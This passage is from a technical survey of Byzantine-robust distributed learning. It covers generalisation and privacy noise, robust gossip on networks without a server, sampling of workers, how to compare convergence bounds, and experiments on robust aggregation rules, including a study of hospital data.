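Greater instability can mean worse predictions. Boudou and colleagues construct a problem with one data point per worker in which the generalisation gap is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). The ratio of the Byzantine gap to the poisoning gap there is of order $(n-f)/\sqrt{f(n-2f)}$, which is 2 at f = n/3 and exceeds √n/2 just below n/2. They simulated the problem with n = 15, f from 1 to 7 and five epochs. The poisoning gap closely followed the theory, and the Byzantine gap was much larger for every f, including f < 5. These runs test the theory only on its own worst case, so they do not show how often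 such gaps arise in ordinary training.

The division by 4(n − f) matters when reading the bounds. Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, conclude from a stability analysis of training without a server that the gap cannot vanish even with unlimited data. Their upper bound does not vanish, but the true gap does if the parameters stay in a bounded region and gradients are bounded, because the honest loss then approaches the population loss uniformly over θ as m grows, whatever the Byzantine workers do. Stability bounds are most useful when data are scarce relative to the size of the model.

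One practical remedy is to have workers commit to a dataset and prove cryptographically that each message is a gradient computed from it. A Byzantine worker can then do no more than a poisoner. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let workers prove this without revealing their data.

### Privacy noise

Workers who don't trust the server with their data can add random noise to each gradient before sending it. Local differential privacy makes the protection precise: changing one data point may change the probability of any set of possible messages from a worker by at most a factor $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small δ. (Here ϵ is the privacy parameter, and smaller means more private.) For gradient descent over T rounds, normal noise with standard deviation

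$$\sigma_{\mathrm{DP}}=\frac{2C\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{m\,\epsilon}$$

in each coordinate is enough. Noise of this kind usually helps generalisation, because it hides the influence of single data points. But it also gives Byzantine vectors more room to hide.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, show that both effects occur, at different noise levels. With little noise, the instability bound gains a term

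$$2\gamma CT\sqrt\kappa\;\sigma_{\mathrm{DP}}\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{n-f}},$$

which grows with the noise. With a lot of noise, a general property of differential privacy takes over. If the loss never exceeds $\ell_\infty$, the instability is at most $\ell_\infty(e^\epsilon-1+\delta)$, which falls towards zero as privacy gets stronger. The generalisation gap can therefore rise and then fall as workers add noise. The change comes at a noise level of order $C\sqrt T/m$, or about 0.1 for C = 1, T = 400 and m = 200.

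The attack with the changed data point explains why the effect of noise reverses. In this attack, Byzantine workers must detect whether a particular point is in the data, which is known as membership inference. While they can detect it, extra noise only widens the range of messages that SMEA will accept from them. Once the noise hides the point, they can no longer tell when to switch.

In experiments with seven workers, one of them Byzantine, and 200 data points per honest worker, the gap rose and then fell for logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST. It behaved similarly for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although the theory doesn't cover that case. The experiments used few workers because SMEA becomes very slow with more.

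Under heavy noise, a model can have a small gap between training loss and population loss and still be poor, because both losses can be high. Noise at any level also makes the honest loss harder to minimise. Boudou and colleagues add that the privacy levels used in practice usually fall in the low-noise range, where more privacy also widens the gap.

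## Guarantees without a server or with only some workers taking part

The theorems so far assume that a server receives a message from every worker in every round. Some systems have no server, and each device exchanges messages with a few neighbours. Others have a server but so many workers that it can contact only a small sample at a time. In both cases, f/n no longer determines how much harm Byzantine workers can do.

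### Gossip averaging

Without a server, each worker i keeps its own parameter vector $\theta_i$. In every round it takes a gradient step on its own loss and then moves towards its neighbours:

$$\theta_i^+ = \theta_i - \eta\sum_j w_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

Here $w_{ij} \ge 0$ is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is a communication step size. This update is called gossip averaging. The weights are symmetric, so an exchange between two honest workers leaves the sum of their values unchanged. If the network is connected and every worker is honest, repeated gossip brings all the workers' values to the average of their starting values.

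One Byzantine worker among thousands can prevent this, as He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, show with a dumbbell-shaped network. Suppose 1,000 workers in group A all hold the number 0. A single link joins them to group B, which also has 1,000 workers, and one Byzantine worker has a link to each group. Consider two cases:

- Group B also holds 0, and the Byzantine worker simulates an entire group that holds 1. The honest average is 0.
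- Group B holds 1, and the Byzantine worker simulates a group that holds 0. The honest average is 1/2.

Workers in A know only their own neighbours, so they cannot tell which link leads to the real group. They therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in one case it is off by at least 1/4. A server that received all 2,001 numbers could take their trimmed mean, which would be off by less than 0.001.

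A Byzantine worker can also send a different message along each link. He et al. therefore measure the weight of the links that Byzantine workers control. Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest worker. If all weights are 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest worker has. In the dumbbell, b = 1, but b is also 1 in a fully connected network with one Byzantine worker, where the damage is slight. A guarantee must therefore also account for how well the honest workers are connected to each other.

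### Algebraic connectivity

The graph Laplacian of the honest network is the matrix W with $W_{ij} = -w_{ij}$ for $i \ne j$ and $W_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$, where all indices refer to honest workers. One round of gossip subtracts ηW times the list of current values. The Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0, because gossip changes nothing when all workers agree. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, $\mu_2$, is the algebraic connectivity (unrelated to the μ in the PL inequality):

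$$\mu_2 = \min_x \frac{\sum_{\text{links}} w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

A small $\mu_2$ means that workers' values can be far apart overall even though most neighbours agree. In the dumbbell, if every worker in A has the value 1 and every worker in B has the value −1, only the one link between A and B contributes to the numerator, which is 4. The denominator is 2,000, so $\mu_2$ is at most 0.002. In a fully connected network with unit weights, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest workers.

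Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue. If there are no faults and $\eta \le 1/\mu_{\max}$, each round multiplies the total squared distance from the average by at most $1 - \eta\mu_2$.

### The spectral limit and a rule that comes close

One classical requirement for robust gossip is that honest workers agree on a point within the convex hull of their starting vectors. With d parameters, iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 workers for this, which is impractical for a model with millions of parameters. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) require only that the honest workers' mean squared distance from their initial average fall by some factor r < 1.

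They prove that no algorithm can guarantee even this on all networks with given values of $\mu_2$ and b unless

$$2b < \mu_2.$$

Giving each honest worker more honest neighbours does not change the limit. In a fully connected network with unit weights, the condition becomes 2f < n − f, or f/n < 1/3. With a server, the limit is 1/2 because each Byzantine worker sends only one message per round.

The theorem rules out only guarantees that describe the network by these two numbers alone, so it does not show that every network with $2b \ge \mu_2$ is unsafe. A guarantee based on a different measure of connectivity might allow more faults on particular networks.

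Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule, CS₊, which clips the differences $\theta_i - \theta_j$ in the gossip update as the multivariate Huber rule does. CS₊ sets the clipping length τ to the largest value for which neighbours of total weight at least 2b have differences of length τ or more. With unit weights, τ is the 2b-th largest length among the differences.

The Byzantine neighbours contribute at most bτ. The honest neighbours with clipped differences have total weight between b and 2b, so by the same argument as for the Huber rule, the squared error of worker i's sum is at most $2b\sum_j w_{ij}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2$, summed over honest neighbours. Let D be the sum of $w_{ij}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2$ over all honest links. Adding up the workers' errors counts every link twice, so the total squared error is at most 4bD. One round of gossip reduces the total squared deviation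 by at least ηD, and the errors can undo at most $\eta\cdot 4bD/\mu_2$ of that. The workers therefore make progress if

$$4b < \mu_2.$$

This threshold allows half as much Byzantine weight as the general limit. In a fully connected network, it means f/n < 1/5. With 20 workers, the rule tolerates three Byzantine workers, while the general limit allows six. A server could tolerate nine if all honest workers had the same data.

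The factor of 2 arises because a worker doesn't know which of its neighbours are honest. A worker that could choose τ to clip an honest weight of exactly b would reach the general limit. Gaucher and colleagues left open whether a practical rule can do this.

Allowing for late messages lowers the threshold further. If workers wait to hear from all their neighbours, a silent Byzantine worker can stop training. Workers can instead proceed once the missing messages have total weight at most b, but the proof then requires $8b < \mu_2$.

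We can't compute $\mu_2$ for the honest network in advance, because it depends on which workers are faulty, but we can bound it. With unit weights, deleting one worker lowers the algebraic connectivity by at most 1. To see this, take the values that minimize the Rayleigh quotient after the deletion and give the deleted worker their mean. Its links then add at most the total squared deviation to the numerator of the quotient. CS₊ is therefore safe if the algebraic connectivity of the whole network exceeds f + 4b. For a fully connected network, this gives n > 5f, the same as before.

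### Six workers by hand

Arrange six workers in three pairs, A, B and C. Each has a link of weight 1 to its partner and to one member of each other pair, so A1 is linked to A2, B1 and C1. Suppose C1 and C2 are Byzantine. Every honest worker then has one Byzantine neighbour, so b = 1. The honest workers form a square. In the order A1, A2, B2, B1, their Laplacian is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

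The vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are eigenvectors of W with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Therefore $\mu_2 = 2 = 2b$, so $\mu_2$ is at the limit.

Let the A workers hold 0 and the B workers hold 4, so that the average is 2 and the mean squared distance from it is 4. Without pair C, one round of gossip with η = 1/4 would move the A workers to 1 and the B workers to 3, and reduce the mean squared distance to 1.

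Now suppose the C workers tell pair A that they hold 0 and pair B that they hold 4. Pair A cannot rule out that B is faulty and C is honest. In that case, all honest workers would already hold 0 and a robust algorithm would have to leave them there, so pair A must stay at 0. By the same reasoning, pair B must stay at 4. The error does not fall, so no algorithm succeeds on this network for every possible faulty pair.

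CS₊ leaves A1 where it is, as expected from this argument. The differences between A1 and its neighbours have lengths 0, 4 and 0. The second largest is 0, so A1 clips every difference to zero. If all six workers were linked and only one were Byzantine, $\mu_2$ would be 5 and b would be 1, so CS₊ would be guaranteed to make progress.

### Agreement and accuracy

Repeated gossip brings honest workers into agreement, but each round can also shift their average. In a fully connected network with n = 20 and f = 2, $\mu_2 = \mu_{\max} = 18$, and one round of CS₊ with η = 1/18 reduces the mean squared distance from the initial honest average to at most 4/9 of its starting value. After many rounds the workers agree completely, but the proof bounds the squared shift in their average only by 4 times the initial variance. With a server that uses the trimmed mean, the corresponding bound is 0.125 times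 the variance after a single step.

For training, Gaucher and colleagues combine gossip with worker momentum and assume B = 0. With enough rounds of gossip between gradient steps, their proof gives an error floor of order

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\mu_2}\cdot\frac{\varphi}{(1-\varphi)^2}\,G^2, \qquad \varphi = \frac{4b}{\mu_2}.$$

Poor connectivity raises this floor twice, through the ratio of eigenvalues and through φ.

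### Comparison with ClippedGossip

ClippedGossip, the earlier algorithm by He and colleagues, also clips the differences between a worker and its neighbours. In their notation each worker's weights, including one for itself, sum to 1, so b is a fraction. Let ν be the spectral gap, which means that one round of fault-free gossip multiplies the distance from the average by at most 1 − ν. Under attack, they prove that the factor is at most

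$$1-\nu+c\sqrt b$$

for some constant c. This is below 1 only if b < ν²/c². For CS₊, b < ν/4 is enough, because $\mu_2 \ge \nu$ with these weights.

The difference is large in poorly connected networks. One of He and colleagues' dumbbell networks has ν = 0.0154. Even if c were only 1, their condition would require b < 0.00024, compared with b < 0.0039 for CS₊. Adding one random link between the two groups raises ν to 0.0286, which multiplies the first bound by 3.4 and the second by 1.9.

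Much of this gap comes from the proof. Gaucher and colleagues reanalysed ClippedGossip and found that $8b < \mu_2$ is enough. But ClippedGossip's theoretical clipping radius depends on which neighbours are honest, so no worker can compute it. The experiments used a substitute radius that the theorem does not cover.

He et al. were the first to prove a convergence rate for non-convex training on general networks. When b is at most of order ν², the squared gradient norm falls to order bG²/ν². In a fully connected network, ν = 1 and this floor has the same form as the one with a server.

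Their experiments also show the risk of workers applying a server's aggregation rule directly to their neighbours' models. In a dumbbell network with no Byzantine workers, one group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the first group reached only 50% accuracy, because these rules treated the one model from the other group as an outlier and discarded it. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip.

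Byzantine workers can exploit the same weak point. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that pushes honest workers apart along the eigenvector for $\mu_2$, which in the six-worker example separates pair A from pair B. On MNIST, with two groups of 13 honest workers, the attack harmed ClippedGossip more than older attacks did, while CS₊ withstood it well.

### When the server samples workers

With a server, the network is no longer an issue, but a sample of workers can contain a larger share of Byzantine ones than the population does. Suppose 15 of 150 workers are Byzantine and the server picks $\hat n$ workers uniformly at random in each round. The chance that exactly k of them are Byzantine is

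$$\binom{15}{k}\binom{135}{\hat n-k}\Big/\binom{150}{\hat n}.$$

Summing this over k ≥ $\hat n$/2 gives the chance that honest workers lack a majority.

| Sample size | At least half Byzantine in one round | At least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | almost certain |
| 5 | 0.0073 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.00095 | 38% |
| 15 | 0.0000057 | 0.3% |
| 26 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00003% |

A sample of ten workers looks safe in any single round but not over a whole run, because one round with too many Byzantine workers can be enough to ruin the model. The calculation assumes that every chosen worker responds. If honest workers are often offline and Byzantine ones never are, the risk is higher than calculated.

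Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general condition. Let $\hat f$ be the number of Byzantine workers that the aggregation rule can handle in a sample, with $f/n < \hat f/\hat n < 1/2$. With probability at least 1 − q, no round out of T exceeds $\hat f$ if

$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln(T/q)}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\,f/n)}, \qquad D(x,y) = x\ln\frac xy+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

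D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how unusual a share x in the sample is when the true share is y. Both sides of the condition depend on $\hat n$, so they also derive a simpler threshold above which a suitable $\hat f$ always exists:

$$\hat n \ge \left\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/q)}{D(1/2,\,f/n)}\right\rceil+2.$$

For the population above, with T = 500 and q = 0.01, the formula gives a sample size of 26. This is cautious, since the table shows that 15 is enough. But the formula depends on f/n rather than on n, so a sample of 26 is also enough for a million workers if a tenth of them are Byzantine. When Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten characters with 30 Byzantine workers out of 150, training failed if they sampled fewer than 30 workers.

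An honest majority prevents collapse but doesn't ensure a low error floor. For a sample of 26 workers, Allouah and colleagues set $\hat f = 11$, which gives the trimmed mean a coefficient κ of 11/(26 − 22) = 2.75. With all 150 workers taking part, κ would be 0.125. For the sample of 26, $\hat f = 9$ would be enough and would lower κ to 1.125, since the exact probability of drawing ten or more Byzantine workers at least once in 500 rounds is 0.4%.

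Larger samples reduce $\hat f/\hat n$, but with diminishing returns. Allouah and colleagues give a second threshold,

$$\hat n \ge \left\lceil\max\Big\{\frac{1}{(1/2-f/n)^2},\,\frac{3n}{f}\Big\}\ln\frac{4T}{q}\right\rceil+2,$$

beyond which $\hat f/\hat n$ is within a constant factor of f/n, so sampling more workers cannot improve the order of the error floor. With 1,000 workers, of which 200 are Byzantine, the threshold is 186. In the population of 150 the formula gives 369, so only full participation is certain to achieve the best order.

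### Surviving a faulty majority

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, allow rounds in which every sampled worker is Byzantine. Their server keeps a running estimate of the honest gradient and updates it in one of two ways:

- In most rounds, a small sample of workers report how much their gradients changed since the last model. The server clips each reported change to a length of at most $2L\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|$, aggregates the results robustly and adds the outcome to its estimate.
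- With a small probability p, it asks a larger group for full gradients and replaces the estimate with their robust aggregate.

If the loss on every data point is L-smooth, clipping leaves uncompressed honest reports unchanged and limits how much a Byzantine majority can add. The larger group needs an honest majority every time. If the population contains 15 Byzantine workers, any group of at least 31 workers has an honest majority.

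The method converges even when the ordinary sample is a single worker, but the proof allows step sizes only up to order p/L, and the error floor is of order G²/p for a fixed Byzantine fraction and aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues object that this floor is 1/p times the optimal one. To keep computation comparable to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, p has to be about one divided by the number of data points per worker, so with 1,000 points each the floor could be 1,000 times the optimal one.

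When all workers have the same data, G = 0 and the floor disappears. Malinovsky and colleagues tested this case with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, and the server sampled four of the 20 per round. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly except in rounds when they held at least three of the four places, and in those rounds they tried to push the model back to its starting point. Such rounds make up only 3.2% of the total, but without clipping they were enough to keep the model near its starting point. With clipping, the model converged to the optimum.

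### Local steps and compressed messages

To save communication, workers often take K gradient steps on their own data before they report the total change. Allouah and colleagues prove that the error floor is then of order

$$\kappa\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+G^2\Big).$$

The noise term falls as K grows because a worker's report is roughly K times the average of K stochastic gradients. Worker momentum could average this noise over many rounds, but sampled workers take part too rarely for that. Local steps let workers with different data drift apart, but if the local step size shrinks like 1/K, the resulting error disappears as T grows. An earlier bound by Data and Diggavi (2021) had a floor that grew in proportion to K.

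With σ² = G² = 1, ten local steps lower the floor from 2κ to 1.1κ, and no number of steps brings it below κ. A batch of ten samples at a single point would reduce the noise just as much, so the advantage of local steps over larger batches is not a lower floor.

Compression shortens each message. Malinovsky and colleagues consider random compressors Q that are unbiased (correct on average) and satisfy $\mathbb{E}\|Q(x)-x\|^2 \le \omega\|x\|^2$. For example, a worker can send a random 1% of the coordinates, each multiplied by 100, which gives ω = 99. Keeping only the largest coordinates does not qualify, because it is biased. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) note that such bias can build up unless the algorithm corrects for it.

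In Malinovsky and colleagues' method, workers compress only the changes in their gradients. The compression error shrinks with these changes as the model converges, so ω reduces the allowed step size but does not appear in the error floor. It can still raise the floor indirectly through p, the probability that workers send full, uncompressed gradients in a round. To keep the average message short, p has to be about 1/(1 + ω). When workers send 1% of the coordinates, p is about 0.01, and the bound on the floor is about 100 times what it would be if they sent full gradients in every round.

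## Comparing guarantees and testing them by experiment

Convergence theorems rarely make the same assumptions, so a smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean a better algorithm. To compare two theorems, we must first state both in the same terms. Even then, we are comparing only what people have proved about the algorithms. Experiments show how algorithms behave against particular attacks on particular data, which is useful but easy to over-interpret.

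### Putting two theorems in the same terms

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Match the fault models and the targets. A bound for mislabelled data does not compete with a bound for arbitrary messages. Dividing a bound on the squared gradient norm by 2μ turns it into a bound on the loss gap, but only if the PL inequality holds.
2. Express both conditions on the aggregation rule in terms of κ. This is not always possible, because some rules have no finite κ. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives centered clipping with a fixed radius as an example.
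3. Insert numbers for n, f, G, B and σ.
4. Check that the error floor is below the loss at the start of training.
5. List what the server must know in advance, such as f, σ or the largest safe step size.
6. Check whether the bound holds in every run or only on average.

Take two theorems about robust gradient descent. Allouah and colleagues assume exact gradients and Ruan and colleagues assume stochastic ones. Both allow arbitrary Byzantine messages, use κ, and bound the squared gradient norm averaged over T rounds, so steps 1 and 2 need no conversion. Let Δ be the initial loss gap. With exact gradients and step size 1/L, the bound is

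$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\Delta}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

With stochastic gradients, one chooses a constant a between 0 and 1/4 and a step size γ of at most a/L. The bound is then

$$\frac{1+2a}{2C}\,\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2) + \frac{\Delta}{C\gamma T} + \frac{2\gamma L\sigma^2}{C(n-f)}, \qquad C = \tfrac12 - 2a - \kappa B^2\big(\tfrac12 + a\big),$$

provided that C is positive. The last two terms vanish if γ shrinks like 1/√T, so the first term is the floor.

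The table uses the running example (n = 20, f = 2, G = B = 1) with the trimmed mean, for which κ = 1/8.

| | Exact gradients | Stochastic, a near 0 | Stochastic, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1/L | near 0 | at most 0.1/L |
| Largest f covered | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Floor without noise | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Floor with σ² = 4 | – | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| Bound holds | in every run | on average | on average |

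Without noise, the two floors agree when a is near 0, so the stochastic theorem's guarantee is no weaker in that limit. Larger steps reduce both accuracy and fault tolerance. A long run uses small steps anyway, so a can be small.

Noise accounts for the rest of the difference, and workers can reduce it with larger batches. If each worker uses four times as many samples per round, σ² falls from 4 to 1 and the floor from 0.71 to 0.29. Exact gradients eliminate the noise but require a pass over all the data in every round. T therefore counts rounds in both theorems, but those rounds require very different amounts of computation.

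Step 4 can rule out a theorem that formally applies. Suppose L = μ = Δ = 1. With six Byzantine workers, the exact-gradient theorem still holds, but under PL its floor on the loss gap is 1.5, which is more than the gap before training. In general, that floor is below the starting gap only if

$$\kappa < \frac{2\mu\Delta}{G^2 + 2\mu\Delta B^2}.$$

Here the right side is 2/3, which allows five Byzantine workers.

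Step 6 also matters here, because 0.71 is an average. Markov's inequality still allows a squared gradient norm of 7.1 in one run out of ten. With L = Δ = 1, smoothness already limits that norm to 2 at the start, so the stochastic theorem gives no useful 90% guarantee in this example. A useful one would require a stronger assumption about the noise.

### A faster rate with a higher floor

Ruan and colleagues also analyse worker momentum, which removes σ² from the floor. Compare their bound for plain stochastic gradients under PL with their bound for momentum without PL. Up to constants, these are

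$$\frac{(1+\kappa)\sigma^2+\kappa G^2}{T} + \frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1+\kappa)\sigma^2+\Delta}{\sqrt T} + \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

The bound for plain gradients concerns the loss gap and shrinks like 1/T. The bound for momentum concerns the squared gradient norm and shrinks like 1/√T. To align the targets, suppose the loss happens to satisfy PL with μ = 1, so that the momentum bound also limits the loss gap. Setting all hidden constants to 1, with σ² = 4 and Δ = 1, gives these values:

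| Rounds T | Plain gradients, 1/T rate | Momentum, 1/√T rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The real constants would move the crossing point, so the table can't be used to decide when to switch. But the ratio of the floors is 1 + σ²/G², up to constants, so with enough noise the method with the faster rate ends up with the weaker guarantee. For PL losses there is no real trade-off, because Ruan and colleagues prove that momentum has both the 1/T rate and the lower floor.

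### The cost of guessing f

The trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, and the server has to guess it. Suppose it guesses $\hat f \ge f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) works out the cost with a version of the zeros-and-ones example. If n − $\hat f$ workers send 0 and $\hat f$ send 1, a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ faults must output 0. But if only f of the zeros are Byzantine, all the ones are honest, and comparing the squared error with the honest variance gives

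$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

If two of 20 workers are Byzantine, guessing that six are raises the lowest possible κ from 0.125 to 0.5, which raises the floor in the exact-gradient theorem from 0.14 to 1. Guessing too low is worse, because two colluding workers can cause an arbitrarily large error in a trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end.

Other parameters can be harder to set. For example, Gaucher and colleagues point out that in practice the server can't compute the radius in the original guarantee for centered clipping.

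### What an attack can show

A simulated attack is one choice of Byzantine messages out of infinitely many. The error it causes is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a rule that withstands every tested attack may still fail against another. For example, centered clipping did well in its first tests, but researchers later designed an attack that it does not stop.

A failure is more conclusive than a success, but it refutes a theorem only if the run met the theorem's assumptions, such as its limits on the number of Byzantine workers, the step size and how much the honest workers' data differ.

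Four attacks appear in many experiments:

- Sign flipping sends the negative of an honest gradient.
- Fall of Empires sends a negative multiple of the honest mean.
- A Little Is Enough shifts every coordinate of the honest mean by a chosen number of honest standard deviations, so that the message looks ordinary.
- Mimic copies one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much influence.

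### Searching for the worst case of κ

A search for bad configurations can only raise the lower bound on κ\*. For a given set of vectors, however, it can check every possible honest group, since there are only 190 when n = 20 and f = 2.

Bareilles and colleagues built their worst cases by hand and plotted the resulting bounds for MultiKrum with n = 100 and f = 10. They used bisection to find the number m of averaged vectors at which the upper bound starts to fall. This number is about 39% of n when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, and it approaches 17% of n as the Byzantine fraction goes to zero.

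The paper's general lower bound for MultiKrum is 0.125 for every m up to 80, the same as the lower bound that holds for all rules. Specific configurations give stronger bounds. In the paper's worst case for Krum, 49 honest workers send 1 and all other workers send 0. The 51 zeros have the lowest scores, so MultiKrum outputs 0 for every m up to 51, and the ratio of squared error to honest variance is 49/41, or about 1.2, almost ten times the general bound. For m = 80, having 20 honest workers send 1 and all others send 0 raises the lower bound from 0.125 to 0.29. The published upper bound there is 2.97, still about ten times the improved lower bound.

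### Least squares with three faulty workers in ten

Allouah and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on least-squares regression with seven honest and three Byzantine workers. Each honest worker held a single data point, which makes the honest gradients differ as much as possible. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training succeeded under all four attacks tested, though more slowly than without faults. Earlier theory could not explain this because it assumed G-gradient dissimilarity, which least squares generally violates.

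The newer theory only partly explains this result. Least squares satisfies (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, but the convergence theorem also requires κB² < 1. For n = 10 and f = 3, the proved κ for mixing with the trimmed mean is 6, so B² must be below 1/6. The formula for convex losses never gives a B² below 1, so the theorem with these constants doesn't guarantee the experiment's success. The actual gradients and attacks were probably much milder than the worst case, but tests of four attacks don't show that a stronger one would also fail.

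### A breakdown at one quarter

The MNIST experiment gave each of ten honest workers images of a single digit and trained a logistic regression model for 500 steps. Allouah and colleagues added between one and nine Byzantine workers, all using sign flipping. They combined mixing with each of the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median. All four combinations failed once Byzantine workers exceeded a quarter of the total, which happened when four or more were added.

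The classical limit of one half does not predict the failure at a quarter, and Allouah and colleagues present their limit of 1/(2 + B²) as the first formal justification for it. This limit matches the experiment if B² = 2, but the experiment did not measure B² independently. "Breakdown" also means different things in the theorem and the experiment. Logistic regression with bounded features has a finite G even with B = 0, so the theorem still allows some finite error bound up to one half. The failure at a quarter shows that the error was too large for the model to be useful, not that it was unbounded. Since the experiment used only one attack, a better attack might succeed with three Byzantine workers or fewer.

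### Estimating G and B

The definitions of G and B involve every possible parameter vector, so nobody can measure them exactly on a real dataset. Allouah and colleagues used a heuristic for the MNIST model:

1. Train without Byzantine workers to find the minimiser θ\*.
2. Pick a remote point, with every coordinate equal to 10,000, and place 101 evenly spaced points on the line from there to θ\*.
3. At each point, compute the variance of the honest gradients and the squared norm of their mean.
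4. For G-gradient dissimilarity, take the largest variance as G².
5. For (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, try 100 values of B² between 0 and (n − 2f)/f. For each, set G² to the largest value of the variance minus B² times the squared norm. Keep the pair that gives the smallest error bound.

The bound based on (G, B) was far smaller than the bound based on G alone, which supports the more flexible definition. But the estimates are not safe to use in a guarantee, because the maximum over 101 points can only underestimate the maximum over the whole space. With 784 parameters, neighbouring points are also about 2,800 units apart, so θ\* is probably the only one near the region that training visits. The step sizes in the MNIST run add up to about 18, so covering 2,800 units would take updates with an average length of about 150 before scaling by the step size.

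The heuristic also cannot predict a breakdown point. It uses only values of B² for which f/n is within the limit, and a finite set of points always gives a finite G². It therefore produces a finite error bound for every f from one to nine, including those for which training failed.

### Where the bound stops being informative

Least squares allows a closer comparison, because L, μ and θ\* have exact formulas. Allouah and colleagues used 20 honest workers with one data point each and between one and 19 Byzantine workers. For convex local losses and an honest loss that satisfies PL, they prove that robust gradient descent with step size 1/L has a loss gap after T rounds of at most

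$$\frac{3\kappa}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*)\|^2 + e^{-\mu T/(3L)}\,\Delta, \qquad\text{if}\quad \kappa\Big(\frac{3L_{\max}}{\mu}-1\Big)\le 1.$$

They estimated κ from the runs as the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all steps and all four attacks. This estimate is a lower bound on κ\*, so the resulting curve is not a guarantee against other attacks. The estimate is still large enough for the proof to apply to the observed runs, because the proof uses κ only to bound the errors that actually occur.

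The bound followed the shape of the measured error on a logarithmic scale, and the match was best when few workers were Byzantine. When more than a quarter were Byzantine, the bound was higher than the initial loss. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to the constants in the proof. The theorem's condition also limits the bound in this range. Since $L_{\max}$ is at least μ, the condition requires κ ≤ 1/2, but no rule has κ\* ≤ 1/2 when f/n is above one quarter, so the formula can then apply only to particular runs with a small measured κ.

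The measured error may include unfinished training as well as Byzantine damage, because of the step size. The theorem assumes 1/L, but the experiment used 0.0001 for 40,000 steps. The proof also works with smaller steps and gives the same floor, but the decaying part of the bound is then still at least $e^{-4\mu}$ times the initial gap at the end of the run. The regularisation term guarantees a μ of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Unless the data made μ much larger, the theorem would allow a fifth or more of the initial gap to remain.

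### Hospitals of unequal size

Most experiments use dozens of equally sized artificial workers. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust rules on three medical datasets that keep the real division between institutions:

- Heart disease: four hospitals and a logistic regression model.
- Breast cancer survival: six regions and a linear survival model.
- Skin lesions: six centres and a linear classifier on features from a fixed image network.

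The study covers 54,214 training runs of eight rules, including plain averaging, with and without weights proportional to each hospital's number of patients or images. Malkani made every hospital the attacker in turn, then every pair, instead of choosing attackers at random. He also repeated the runs without the attacking hospital. The honest loss leaves out a Byzantine worker's data, so these control runs are the right baseline for judging a robustness guarantee.

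The largest skin-lesion centre, centre 0, holds 53.4% of the training images. The table shows balanced accuracy, which counts all classes equally, when every centre is honest but the server still defends against one attacker. The last two columns, which exclude the A Little Is Enough attack, show how many percentage points accuracy changed when centre 0 attacked, compared with runs without it.

| Rule | Honest, unweighted | Honest, weighted | Attack, unweighted | Attack, weighted |
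|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6% | 54.8% | −8.5 | −17.6 |
| Median | 44.3% | 48.9% | −3.8 | −25.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 49.0% | −3.3 | −19.5 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 54.6% | −2.9 | −16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 48.8% | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| MultiKrum | 48.0% | 52.7% | +2.0 | −1.7 |

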